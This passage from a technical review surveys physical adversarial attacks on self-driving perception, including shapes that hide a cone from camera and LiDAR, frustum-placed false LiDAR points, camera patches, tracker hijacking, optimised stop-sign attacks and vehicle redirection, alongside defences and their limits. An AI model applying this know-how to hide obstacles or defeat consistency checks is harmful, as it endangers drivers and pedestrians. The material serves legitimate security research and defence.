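Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, the two open-source driving systems mentioned earlier, use late fusion with hand-written rules. Such rules are easier to debug than a network, and developers can swap one detector without retraining the other. But the rules must specify what the car does when only one detector reports an object. If the car accepts the object, an attacker can create a false car by deceiving one sensor but must deceive both to hide a real one. Requiring both detectors to agree reverses this, so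 deceiving one sensor is enough to hide a real car.

In some systems, a detector finds a car in the camera image, and a second network then examines only the LiDAR points in that direction. If the detector misses the car, the second network never receives the car's points.

### One object that misleads both sensors

An attacker could corrupt both sensors by combining stickers with a laser, but would then have to coordinate two attacks. Cao and colleagues noticed that an object's shape affects both sensors, because a dent moves laser points and also changes the shading and outline in the picture. Their method, MSF-ADV, searches for a shape that neither sensor's detector recognises as an obstacle:

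minimise E[ L_a(t(Sᵃ)) + λ · L_r(Sᵃ, S) ] over all Sᵃ with Δ(Sᵃ, S) ≤ ε

S is an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, stored as a mesh of small triangles. Sᵃ is the altered object, made by moving only the corners of the triangles. Each t is a random rotation and shift, and E averages over them, as in expectation over transformation. L_r penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and any part that would lie below the road. Δ measures how far the corners have moved, and ε limits that distance.

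L_a is low when the detectors miss the object. The program computes it in four steps:

1. A LiDAR renderer follows each laser ray to the place where it first hits the object, and adds the resulting points to a recorded point cloud.
2. A camera renderer draws the same object into the matching photograph. The calibration matrix ensures that both renderers place the object at the same spot on the road.
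3. The program prepares the picture and the point cloud in the way the driving system does.
4. It runs both detectors and adds up their confidence that an object is there.

The sum of the confidences replaces the fusion rules, which have no useful gradient. If both detectors miss the cone, no fusion rule can recover it.

Both renderers are differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a small movement of each corner changes each pixel and laser point. But a gradient search can't use the preparation in step 3. Apollo divides space into cells and describes each cell by summaries, such as the number of points in it and their average height. Because a point is either in a cell or outside it, a small movement usually changes nothing, unless it pushes the point into the next cell, in which case the summaries change suddenly.

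Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a soft one. For a cell of length L, width W and height H, a point's membership is

(1 − d(Δu)/L) · (1 − d(Δv)/W) · (1 − d(Δw)/H)

where Δu, Δv and Δw are the point's distances from the cell's centre along the three axes. The standard choice, trilinear interpolation, sets d(Δu) = Δu. Take a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and a cell with sides of length 1 and its centre at (1, 1, 0). The distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so membership is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. The point lies inside this cell, so the correct value is 1. Interpolation assigns the missing half to neighbouring cells, and the attack would be working with a blurred version of what the detector receives.

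The improved version uses tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1:

d(Δu) = L/2 + (L/2) · tanh(μ · (Δu − L/2))

The number μ sets how steeply d rises. If μ is large, d is almost 0 for distances below half the cell's length and almost L for distances above it. All three distances in the example are below 0.5, so each factor is about 1 and membership comes out at 1.0. The function still changes smoothly near the cell's edge, where the search needs a gradient. The program can count the points in a cell by adding up their memberships, and it calculates the other summaries in a similar way. The attack's success depended more on μ than on any other setting.

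### How the altered cone did in tests

The main tests used two LiDAR networks from Apollo and two camera networks, one from Apollo and one from Autoware.AI. Cao and colleagues rendered each object, usually 7 metres ahead of the car, into 100 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They chose scenes in which the detectors found the ordinary version of the object every time, and counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and LiDAR detectors missed the altered version.

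| Test | Sensors | Result with the altered object | Result with the ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered into 100 scenes per object | Camera and LiDAR | Missed in 91–100% of scenes | Always found |
| 3D-printed 75 cm cube on a real road | LiDAR only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames | Missed in 15 of 99 frames |
| 3D-printed cone on a miniature road | Camera and LiDAR | Missed at 18 of 20 positions | Missed at 1 of 20 positions |
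| Apollo in a driving simulator at 30 km/h | Camera and LiDAR | Collision in 100 of 100 runs | No collisions in 100 runs |

When each corner could move by up to 2 cm along each axis, the attack hid cones and benches every time in the rendered scenes, and toy cars 91% to 97% of the time. Random dents of a similar average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so damage alone does not explain the attack's success. With a limit of half a centimetre, the designed shape still succeeded 76% of the time. In a survey, 105 online workers generally found the altered cone as innocent-looking as the original.

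The physical evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. The researchers lost access to the test car early in the project, so they tested the cube only against an older Apollo LiDAR network, with no camera. The miniature road was about one seventh of real size, and all 20 positions lay in a small area that corresponds to roughly 3 metres from the sensors, which is too close for a car to stop at ordinary speeds. No one drove a real self-driving car towards the full-size cone.

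Cao and colleagues also had full knowledge of the networks, though a toy car designed for one pair of networks fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time. They tested only rule-based fusion and networks from 2020 or earlier. The best of the simple defences, smoothing the inputs, cut the attack's success rate to 66% without making the detectors miss ordinary cones. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could include it in the search.

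These tests show that an attacker can corrupt both sensors at once with a single object and no timing equipment, at least if the attacker knows the software.

### An object on the roof

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a network that merges image and LiDAR features. They optimised the shape and colours of an object that would sit on a car's roof and hide the whole car from the network. The same object had to work on every car in a dataset. They rendered it into recordings from KITTI and from XENITH, a larger collection from North American cities.

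The search could use gradients from the LiDAR part of the network, the camera part or both. In every case, the object appeared in both sensors' data:

| Detector | Part of the detector attacked | Cars hidden on KITTI | Cars hidden on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Fusion | None (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Fusion | LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Fusion | Camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
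| Fusion | Both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Combining camera and LiDAR protected well against an attack on the LiDAR part alone. It gave no benefit on KITTI, and made matters worse on XENITH, when the attacker also targeted the camera part. Tu and colleagues counted a car as hidden unless a predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU above 0.7, so some "hidden" cars were detected, but in the wrong place.

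The object also made the network detect cars that did not exist, sometimes far behind the real one. Two things many metres apart on the road can be only a few pixels apart in a picture, so the network may attach the object's image features to distant LiDAR points. This problem is worse when the car is moving, because a rotating LiDAR measures different directions at slightly different moments while a camera takes the whole picture at once, so the pixels and points don't line up exactly.

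Adversarial training worked fairly well against attacks that hide a car. Together with a step that filters noise from the image features, it reduced the share of hidden XENITH cars from 43.2% to 3.6%. The share of attacks that created a false car fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%, because training doesn't correct a wrong match between pixels and LiDAR points. The test used the kind of object the network had trained on, so the results may not hold for other attacks.

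### Adding radar and other sensors

Cao and colleagues suggested that adding cameras and LiDARs in different positions, or a radar, could make their attack harder. They didn't expect radar to solve the problem, since an object's shape affects radar echoes too.

Three years later, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked camera, LiDAR and radar together with a single type of object. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR perception, a smooth metal surface deflects the radar's waves, a coloured patch misleads the camera, and the object's reflective properties disturb the LiDAR. In a test of the attack on a real self-driving vehicle, two small objects kept another vehicle continuously hidden from the perception system. This is better physical evidence than the miniature road, and it shows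 that adding a radar doesn't guarantee that at least one sensor will stay correct.

Newer work addresses other limits of the cone attack. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) designs objects using only the confidence values that camera and fusion detectors return, and reports that the objects also work on other perception systems. An attacker would still need a copy of some detector to query. *AdvMTO* (2026) attacks detectors that combine data from several moments in time. It generates camera and LiDAR data from the same object throughout a sequence, so that the attack also works through the information the detector keeps from earlier frames.

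### False points in line with a real car

An attacker may not need to corrupt every sensor if the fusion software accepts false data from one. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested false LiDAR points meant to look like a car but placed without regard to the camera image. Three of the four fusion detectors generally accepted the false car less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNET, did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

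The researchers then placed the false points where they would match the camera image. A single image shows an object's direction but not its distance, so the outline of a car fits a car anywhere within a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens outwards from the camera. The frustum attack places the false points behind or in front of a real car but within its frustum. The camera correctly detects a car in that direction, which appears to confirm the false LiDAR points.

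A false car placed behind a real one can pass the matching rule for late fusion. Suppose the real car is 25 metres away and the false one is 7 metres behind it. At 32 metres, a car looks 25/32, or 78%, as wide and as tall as it does at 25 metres, so its outline covers 61% of the area. If the smaller outline lies inside the larger one, their IoU is 0.61, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If the real car is 50 metres away, the same 7-metre gap gives an IoU of 0.77. Hallyburton and colleagues likewise found that the attack generally worked better when the real car was farther away.

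In one example, an attack added 20 false points 7 metres behind a car that had 238 real points. The detector was Frustum PointNet, which uses the camera image to select LiDAR points and returns one 3D box for each car in the image. It put the box around the false points, so its output did not include the real car.

The simulations covered more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which combine camera and LiDAR, using at most 200 false points. For nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a false car. At 35 metres, some combination hid the real car about half the time for every detector except EPNET. A single attempt would succeed less often, because these figures count a success if any combination worked, and an attacker can't try them all on a passing car. But the attack requires no knowledge of the detector,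 and a random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a car.

A tracker should reject sudden jumps, so Hallyburton and colleagues also moved the false points gradually. In a simulated motorway scene, five false detections over one second made the tracker estimate that the car ahead was accelerating away, although its true distance had not changed. Adaptive cruise control would then speed up towards it. In another test, false points in front of a real car made Apollo brake hard. The researchers added these points to recorded data, then replayed Apollo's commands in a simulator.

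Hallyburton and colleagues placed the points with real equipment, but the LiDAR was stationary and of an old type that fires at fixed intervals. Randomising the timing would probably weaken the attack by scattering the points along the line of sight. The detectors are also old by now. *ATLAS* (2026) is a newer benchmark that simulates false and missing points in Waymo recordings. It includes current camera-LiDAR detectors and others that use several frames.

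### A camera patch inside a fusion network

The frustum attack exploits the camera's inability to measure distance. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked the camera picture itself and left the LiDAR data unaltered. They explain why this can work with a tiny network that has two image features, a₁ and a₂, and three LiDAR features, b₁ to b₃. The network computes each fused feature as a weighted sum:

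cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

If a patch changes a₁ by Δ, each fused feature changes by wᵢ₁Δ. For example, with a weight of 0.3 and a change of −5, the fused feature falls by 1.5. The LiDAR features are still correct, but the later layers receive only the sum. A network could learn to ignore implausible image features, but training on ordinary recordings does little to encourage this.

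Cheng and colleagues tested six fusion models on nuScenes with full knowledge of each model. They searched for the parts of the image where changes did the most harm. In four models, these were mostly the objects themselves. The other two, BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU, were sensitive almost everywhere, so a patch on the road could hide nearby cars and pedestrians.

In one scene, a road patch reduced BEVFusion-PKU's average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 and BEVFusion-MIT's from 0.886 to 0.553, but had almost no effect on the other four camera-LiDAR models. A patch on the back of a vehicle worked on all six, cutting their average confidence in detecting that vehicle from 0.728 to 0.156 while hardly changing the detection of other objects. A camera-only model lost a slightly larger share of its confidence, which fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so the LiDAR data provided only a little protection.

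A sensor can add little accuracy and still create a large weakness, as the cameras did in BEVFusion-PKU. Adding them raised the model's average precision only from 0.649 to 0.679 across nuScenes. In one scene, a road patch lowered it by more than ten times that gain, although a single scene isn't directly comparable with the whole dataset.

The two models that failed under the road patch process images with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet-50, which works more locally, the model's sensitive areas were more concentrated on objects. Developers can therefore limit the effect of a road patch by choosing a more local image network, though this would not stop a patch on the vehicle itself.

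Cheng and colleagues printed a road patch and photographed three people near it. They replaced the front-camera images in existing recordings with these photographs but kept the original LiDAR data, which showed pedestrians in similar positions. The model's average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. In a separate test, a larger patch worked from 7 to 9 metres away but had almost no effect at 10 metres, so such a patch is mainly a danger to a car that is waiting or moving slowly. The researchers did not test a complete driving system.

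Radar doesn't necessarily compensate for a bad picture either. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that several camera-radar networks perform worse when only the camera image is degraded and the radar data are correct. Even the mildest setting, a vertical motion blur, cut object detection performance by about 20%.

In late fusion, a camera patch changes only the camera's detections, and the result depends on how much weight the fusion rules give each sensor. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an earlier LiDAR-only attack succeeded on Apollo because Apollo gave more weight to LiDAR. If so, a camera patch might have little effect there, though a false laser signal could have more.

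### Checking one sensor against another

A consistency check looks for measurements that can't all be true. Some use only LiDAR data. CARLO, described earlier, rejects a supposed car if laser pulses pass through it. ShadowCatcher examines the area behind a detected object, where a solid object should block the laser and leave a gap in the point cloud.

Other checks compare the sensors. LIFE, designed for a car with stereo cameras and a LiDAR, combines three tests:

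- It matches the objects that the camera and the LiDAR detect.
- It picks recognisable points in the camera pictures, calculates their distances and looks for LiDAR points at the same places.
- It predicts what each sensor should record next and compares the prediction with the actual data.

Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt two defenses, CARLO and ShadowCatcher, and tested them against successful frustum attacks. CARLO missed 92% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the detector, because few laser pulses pass through the false object. SVF, a redesigned detector from the researchers who made CARLO, accepted 90%. ShadowCatcher missed 58% to 91% on the four fusion detectors, but it also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, which makes it useless in a car. Its designers had reported better results, which Hallyburton and colleagues attribute partly to tuning on the test data and to using true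 object positions that a car would not have.

An attacker can also exploit the CARLO check to hide a real car. False points placed behind the car make laser pulses appear to have passed through it, so CARLO rejects it as fake. With 200 false points, this attack hid more than 40% of cars 50 metres away.

LIFE was well suited to detecting ordinary false points. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that it would miss the frustum attack, but did not test this. LIFE's object matching compares positions in the picture, where the real and false cars appear in the same place, and its distance test covers only a small set of points. LIFE's designers had acknowledged that it can't detect false objects directly behind or very near real ones.

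A denser distance check might do better at short range. With the stereo camera from the earlier example, a car at 25 metres shifts by 8 pixels between the two pictures and one at 32 metres by 6.25, a difference that software can measure. At 50 and 57 metres, the shifts are 4 and 3.5 pixels, and a half-pixel difference is easy to lose in noise. A radar that detects the real car would also give its distance, but Hallyburton and colleagues did not test radar.

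Suppose a check does nothing more than compare which objects the two sensors detect in the picture. It would notice some attacks and miss others:

| Attack | LiDAR detects | Camera detects | Does the check notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False laser points on an empty road | A car | Nothing | Yes |
| Camouflage on a real car | A car | Nothing | Yes |
| Laser attack that hides a real car | Nothing | A car | Yes |
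| Frustum attack | A car at the wrong distance | A car | No |
| Altered traffic cone | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The first two rows also show that detecting a conflict between the sensors is not enough to decide whether to brake. In both, the LiDAR detects a car and the camera doesn't, but in one case the road is empty and in the other the self-driving car has to brake. A rule that uses only these two outputs can't get both cases right. Cheng and colleagues similarly point out that when a system raises an alarm because its sensors disagree, it remains uncertain which sensor to trust.

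A third sensor could break the tie when the camera and LiDAR disagree. If two of the three have to agree, an attacker who corrupts only one can't hide a car or make a false one appear. This works only if the other two would normally detect the object. Ordinary radar has trouble with stationary objects, and a plastic cone reflects little of its signal, so the vote could fail even if nobody attacks the radar. The three-sensor attack by Zhu and colleagues would defeat the vote directly.

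Attackers can also coordinate two signals so that both sensors detect the same false object. Khan, Islam and Hasan combined simulated infrared light aimed at the camera with false LiDAR points, and the fusion software accepted the false object with high confidence. The demonstration was digital, so it doesn't show that anyone could aim and time both signals on the road. LIFE is a defence that checks whether sensors agree, so their review slightly overstates the research gap when it lists such defences as absent. However, none of the checks described here has stopped an attacker who designed the false data to pass it.

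If the sensors disagree and the software can't tell which is right, the car can slow down while it collects more measurements. An attacker could exploit this to hold up traffic, but the car would have more time to stop for an obstacle that one of its sensors had missed.

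## From a fooled detector to a wrong manoeuvre

Most of the success rates so far count single frames or pictures. If a sticker makes a detector miss a stop sign in 70% of frames, the attack has component-level success, because the targeted model gives wrong outputs. System-level success means that the whole vehicle behaves wrongly, for instance by driving past the sign without stopping. Many attacks achieve only component-level success.

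A missed obstacle leads to a crash only if all of these conditions hold:

- The detector keeps missing the obstacle at the distances where braking would still help.
- The tracker drops the obstacle or never accepts it.
- No other module objects, such as a second sensor or a map.
- The planner acts on the error and keeps the car moving towards the obstacle.
- No driver or automatic emergency brake steps in.

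If each condition had a 50% chance of holding once the previous ones held, about 3% of attacks would end in a crash. The real odds vary between attacks, and an attacker can directly influence several of the conditions.

### How a tracker bridges missed frames

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the most common kind of tracker. It stores a position and a velocity for every object and repeats four steps with each new frame:

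1. It predicts where each known object should be by now.
2. It matches the new detections to these predictions, usually by how much the boxes overlap.
3. It corrects the position and velocity of every object that has a match.
4. It starts a track for a new object only after H frames of steady detection, and deletes a track only after R frames without a match.

Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set H to 0.2 seconds and R to 2 seconds. At 30 frames a second, that is 6 and 60 frames, so a hiding attack has to succeed for 60 frames in a row to erase an object. If each frame were an independent try, an attack with a 98% per-frame success rate would manage this about 30% of the time, and one with a 90% rate about 0.2% of the time.

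The car's speed limits how many frames the attacker has. At 60 km/h and ten frames a second, a car moves 1.67 metres per frame and goes from 40 to 20 metres from the obstacle in 12 frames. At 20 metres, it has to brake fully to stop in time. If R is two seconds, or 20 frames, the tracker still holds the obstacle at that point even if the detector has missed it in all 12 frames. So the attack would have to start working at least 53 metres away.

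Other settings give much less protection. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses Apollo's value of six frames for R. At ten frames a second, the track would then disappear after 10 metres. If we again assume that frames are independent, an attack that succeeds in 70% of frames would produce six misses in a row on about a third of approaches, and one that succeeds in 90% would do so on about 85%.

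A long memory also has a weakness, which Jia and colleagues exploited. Their patch makes the detector report a vehicle slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matches this detection to the vehicle's existing track and calculates that the vehicle is moving sideways. The predicted position soon drifts too far for correct detections to match it. The false track then continues for up to R frames, while the real vehicle needs H new detections before it gets its own track.

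Jia and colleagues tested their attack on 20 recorded driving clips. Attacking three frames in a row moved the vehicle's track nearly 100% of the time, while attacks that only erased the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time. With the recommended settings, the real vehicle would be missing for only 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres. The false track seems more dangerous, because it could make a parked car appear to pull out for two seconds and trigger hard braking. The tests altered recorded video, so no car reacted to these tracks.

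### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with three kinds of attack pattern and filmed them from the driving lane, at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They ran four detectors on the videos and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance bands. In a driving simulator, they then randomly dropped detections of the sign so that the detection rates matched those measured. The rest of the system consisted of a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard control software.

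The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs for each combination. None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line, although the most effective one had a component-level success rate of 71.2%.

That rate overstates the attack's effect, because it is a plain average over the nine distance bands and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Scored the same way, an unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of about 66%. The attack did little at distances where the detector normally worked well. At 5 to 10 metres, for example, YOLO v2 still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames.

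Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two choices in how researchers had designed the patterns. Earlier attacks practised on signs of many sizes in the picture, with every size equally likely. But the width of a sign in pixels is

s = L · f / D

where L is its real width, f the focal length in pixels and D the distance. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has about size s is therefore proportional to 1/s². Suppose a sign is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres, 50 at 20 metres and 100 at 10 metres. The car spends twice as many frames in the 25–50 range as in the 50–100 range, while uniform sampling gives the second range twice the weight of the first.

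The earlier attacks were also optimised for distances that don't matter. Once the car is closer to the sign than its braking distance, it can't stop in time even if it detects the sign, so hiding the sign gains the attacker nothing. The redesigned attack, SysAdv, is optimised only for the range between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector normally finds the sign, and it uses the correct mix of sizes.

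With both changes, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average, compared with none before. This average leaves out combinations in which it also ran unaltered signs. Correcting only the sizes gave 20%, and correcting only the range gave 28%. The results for YOLO v5, the newest detector in the study, show why the distances matter so much:

| Distance to the sign | Sign missed, original attack | Sign missed, redesigned attack |
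|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |

The redesigned attack worked better at higher speeds, because a faster car has to react while the stop sign is still small in the picture and easier to hide. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to brake, and it ran the sign every time. At 30 mph it needs about 15 metres, and it ran the sign in 80% of runs. At 25 mph it could still stop after detecting the sign at 10 to 15 metres, and the attack failed until Wang and colleagues smoothed the pattern. The car then ran the sign in 10% of runs.

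The finding that older attacks have no effect on driving does not hold in every test. In a further test at 35 mph with gentle braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware.AI, which drops an object after five missed frames. Harder braking reduced both rates to zero. An older attack that prints a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs before the redesign and 82% after it.

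Dropping detections at random probably also made the tracker look more protective than it is. Neighbouring video frames are very similar, so real misses tend to come in clusters, and a tracker can't bridge long clusters. On the other hand, the simulated car had no LiDAR or map to check the camera against, and some commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it. The attacks also required full knowledge of the detector.

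### Do end-to-end planners lose these buffers?

An end-to-end planner is a single network that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. It does not have to produce a list of objects, so there may be no separate tracker for an attack to outlast. Most of these systems still have some ordinary software around the network.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested what that software does. They ran three camera-based driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA driving simulator. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that each program's steering and braking determined what its camera recorded next. The attacker knew the network but not the software around it.

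Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer TCP and NEAT off course changed the path the network planned, but the car stayed in its lane. Both programs compare the planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the car left its lane. The attack failed on NEAT even without the rule, probably because of its controller, the software that converts a path into steering commands. In one simulated town, TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations.

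These programs therefore still have safeguards against only some errors. A GPS rule can correct a wrong turn, but it would not override an unnecessary stop.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, on two programs that combine cameras with LiDAR. They simulated camera faults that an attacker could cause with sound waves or electromagnetic interference, and added small pixel changes that create ghost objects. The LiDAR data stayed correct. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A car that finishes the route scores 100 × 0.7 = 70 if it runs one red light, and 60 if it hits another vehicle.

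Blur, which imitates the effect of sound on a camera's image stabiliser, did the most damage:

| Frames with blur | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every fourth | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Both programs' worst scores were more than 97% below normal, even though their LiDAR data was correct. But these scores come from one 1,130-metre route, where a single offence can lower the score by 40 points. Other results were erratic. When interference added coloured strips to the picture, Transfuser scored 100 with severe strips in every fourth frame but only 21.6 with strips in every 11th.

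Interfuser has a safety controller, which Sahu and colleagues credit for its smaller losses. The controller also made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the normal route, and Interfuser scored higher under several attacks than under none. The tests are good evidence that constant blur can ruin these two programs' driving, but weak evidence about attacks on occasional frames.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested planners without a closed loop, using the NAVSIM benchmark. NAVSIM gives a planner a recorded scene and checks the planned path for collisions and other dangers. That path does not affect the next picture, so the planner cannot correct a bad path.

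All four planners in the study score a fixed set of possible paths and select the one with the highest score. If a safe path scores 4.1 and a dangerous one 3.9, an attack only has to shift the difference by a little more than 0.2. These planners also have no separate check for collisions after the selection. Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a single patch for each planner, with full knowledge of its network, and pasted it digitally onto vehicles in the recorded pictures:

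| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, patch | Unsafe time to collision, no patch | Unsafe time to collision, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 13.6% | 4.9% | 22.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 10.7% | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 9.1% | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Time to collision is how long the car has before it would hit something if nothing changed. A random patch raised DiffusionDrive's unsafe rate only to 7.1%, so most of the increase comes from the optimisation. Norm-bounded changes to the whole front-camera image were far more harmful, causing collision rates between 26% and 51%, but they require access to the camera feed.

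Developers can reverse the decision to omit a collision check. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a safety filter between the chosen path and the car's controls. This would restore one of the safeguards of a modular system, provided that the filter's information about the surroundings comes from a source other than the attacked image.

### Redirecting a car instead of crashing it

A collision check can't stop an attack that makes the car drive normally but to the wrong place. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) describe JackZebra, in which an attacker's vehicle drives ahead of the target and shows patterns on a screen on its rear. A camera records how the target responds, and software changes the pattern when it drifts from the attacker's route. The screen switches off at red lights so that the target obeys them as usual.

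In closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, the attack brought the target car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving programs. It succeeded on 12 or 13 of the 13 routes with one junction, but on only 10 of the 13 routes with three junctions. In a comparison of selected routes, the redirected car ran no red lights but failed to stop fully at two of five stop signs. Heavy rain and reflections from a low sun weakened the attack.

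One of the two programs was TCP, whose GPS rule had blocked the steering attacks of Wong and colleagues. Sun and colleagues used a different version, and it is unclear whether that version kept the rule. Unlike a patch on the road, their attack can also correct itself continuously. The paper reports no simulated runs with the same vehicle ahead and a blank screen, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the patterns rather than from a tendency to follow the vehicle in front.

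A single driving score may not distinguish an attack that redirects the car from one that merely stops it. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore counts blocked cars separately from those that leave the road or their assigned route. The most direct defence against redirection is to compare the car's position with its planned route, which doesn't require analysing the camera image.

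### What simulators and small vehicles leave out

CARLA's pictures are simpler than real ones, but even its simulated light bleached the patches of Wong and colleagues, who switched off lighting effects on them. Their stopping patch for TCP also failed unless they corrected for how the simulator displayed its colours. A real attacker couldn't switch off changing sunlight, dirt or camera settings. Outside simulation, the printed cone that caused a collision in every simulated run has fooled camera and LiDAR together only on a miniature road.

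Simulators can also make attacks look less effective than they are. If a simulated detector works perfectly apart from the attack, the system starts with a larger safety margin than it would have in rain or at night. Wong and colleagues also attacked only driving programs that, as far as they know, no real vehicle uses. A commercial system may have better networks and more safeguards, or different weaknesses.

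Tests on hardware remove some of these assumptions but introduce others. Sun and colleagues put a phone on the back of a small model car and drove it indoors ahead of a second one. In one room, the pattern for "left" changed the second car's average steering angle from 1.4 degrees to the right to 20.5 degrees to the left. The test confirms that a real camera can pick up the pattern, but it did not involve traffic or a route to a destination.

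*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on small vehicles with one camera, driving at 1 to 2 metres per second. Most of the attacks assumed that someone had already broken into the vehicle's software. The exception was a projector that put false lane lines on the track. It shifted the steering by 0.27 on the vehicle's own scale, compared with 0.72 when the attacker replaced the steering command directly. In another test, the vehicle's own computer calculated the adversarial pictures, which cut its frame rate by 68.5%, so part of the steering error may come from the delay and not from the pictures. The results are little evidence of whether a full-size car would recover, because the vehicles were slow and had no tracker or second sensor.

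Using a full-size car doesn't guarantee a system-level test either. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three path-predicting networks live in an Audi Q8, but the predictions never controlled the car. The attack altered the positions and speeds that the networks received, more precisely than any sticker or projector could, and caused errors of up to about 8 metres at the end of the predicted path. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) caused average steering errors of up to 29 degrees, but on recorded driving videos, where the network's output doesn't affect the camera's view. In a closed loop, such errors might add up until the car left the road, or the network might correct them as the view changed.

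The low-speed LiDAR trial on an Autoware vehicle is still one of the few physical closed-loop tests.

### Checking whether the pictures agree over time

Real scenes change gradually from one frame to the next, so software can look for pictures that don't fit the previous ones. Sahu and colleagues built a small network that compares the overlapping views of three cameras, then compares the current set of pictures with the previous set. It labels the current set as normal or as one of the three attacks in their study, taking about 0.16 milliseconds per decision. The car could respond to an alarm by slowing to a safe stop.

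The detector that compares frames labelled all 4,450 test examples correctly. An older detector that classifies pictures got 98.1% right, so the test could not show much benefit from comparing frames. Both had trained on the same three attacks. Two methods that learned only what normal pictures look like caught the blur but none of the ghost-object attacks, which suggests that an unfamiliar attack could be much harder to recognise.

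The perfect score is also compatible with a troublesome number of false alarms. The test included 1,780 normal examples. By a standard statistical rule, zero errors in that many independent tries is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 decisions a second, that rate could produce up to about 120 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but give a short attack more time to work.

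Checks over time are suited to catching attacks that come and go, such as a burst of interference or a vehicle that suddenly seems to move sideways. They are less suited to catching a printed patch, which stays in place and grows in the picture as the car approaches, just as a real object does. A check on detections might flag a stop sign that vanished at 15 metres, but not one that the patch had hidden from the start. Sahu and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the detector. They expect such attacks to be difficult because the sound or interference would have to be very precise, but that argument does not apply to someone who can design a patch in advance.

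## Evidence from cars on sale and on public roads

Most of the driving systems in the last section were simulated, small or open-source. Cars on sale are harder to study because manufacturers keep the software secret and researchers have to borrow, rent or buy the vehicles. Earlier tests of attacks with printed signs on such cars each covered only one car model.

### Three sign attacks on four production cars

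*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether published attacks work on the sign recognition in ordinary cars. In these cars, a camera behind the windscreen reads road signs and a display shows them to the driver. Ningfei Wang, who also led the simulated stop-sign study in the last section, presented the results at NDSS in 2025.

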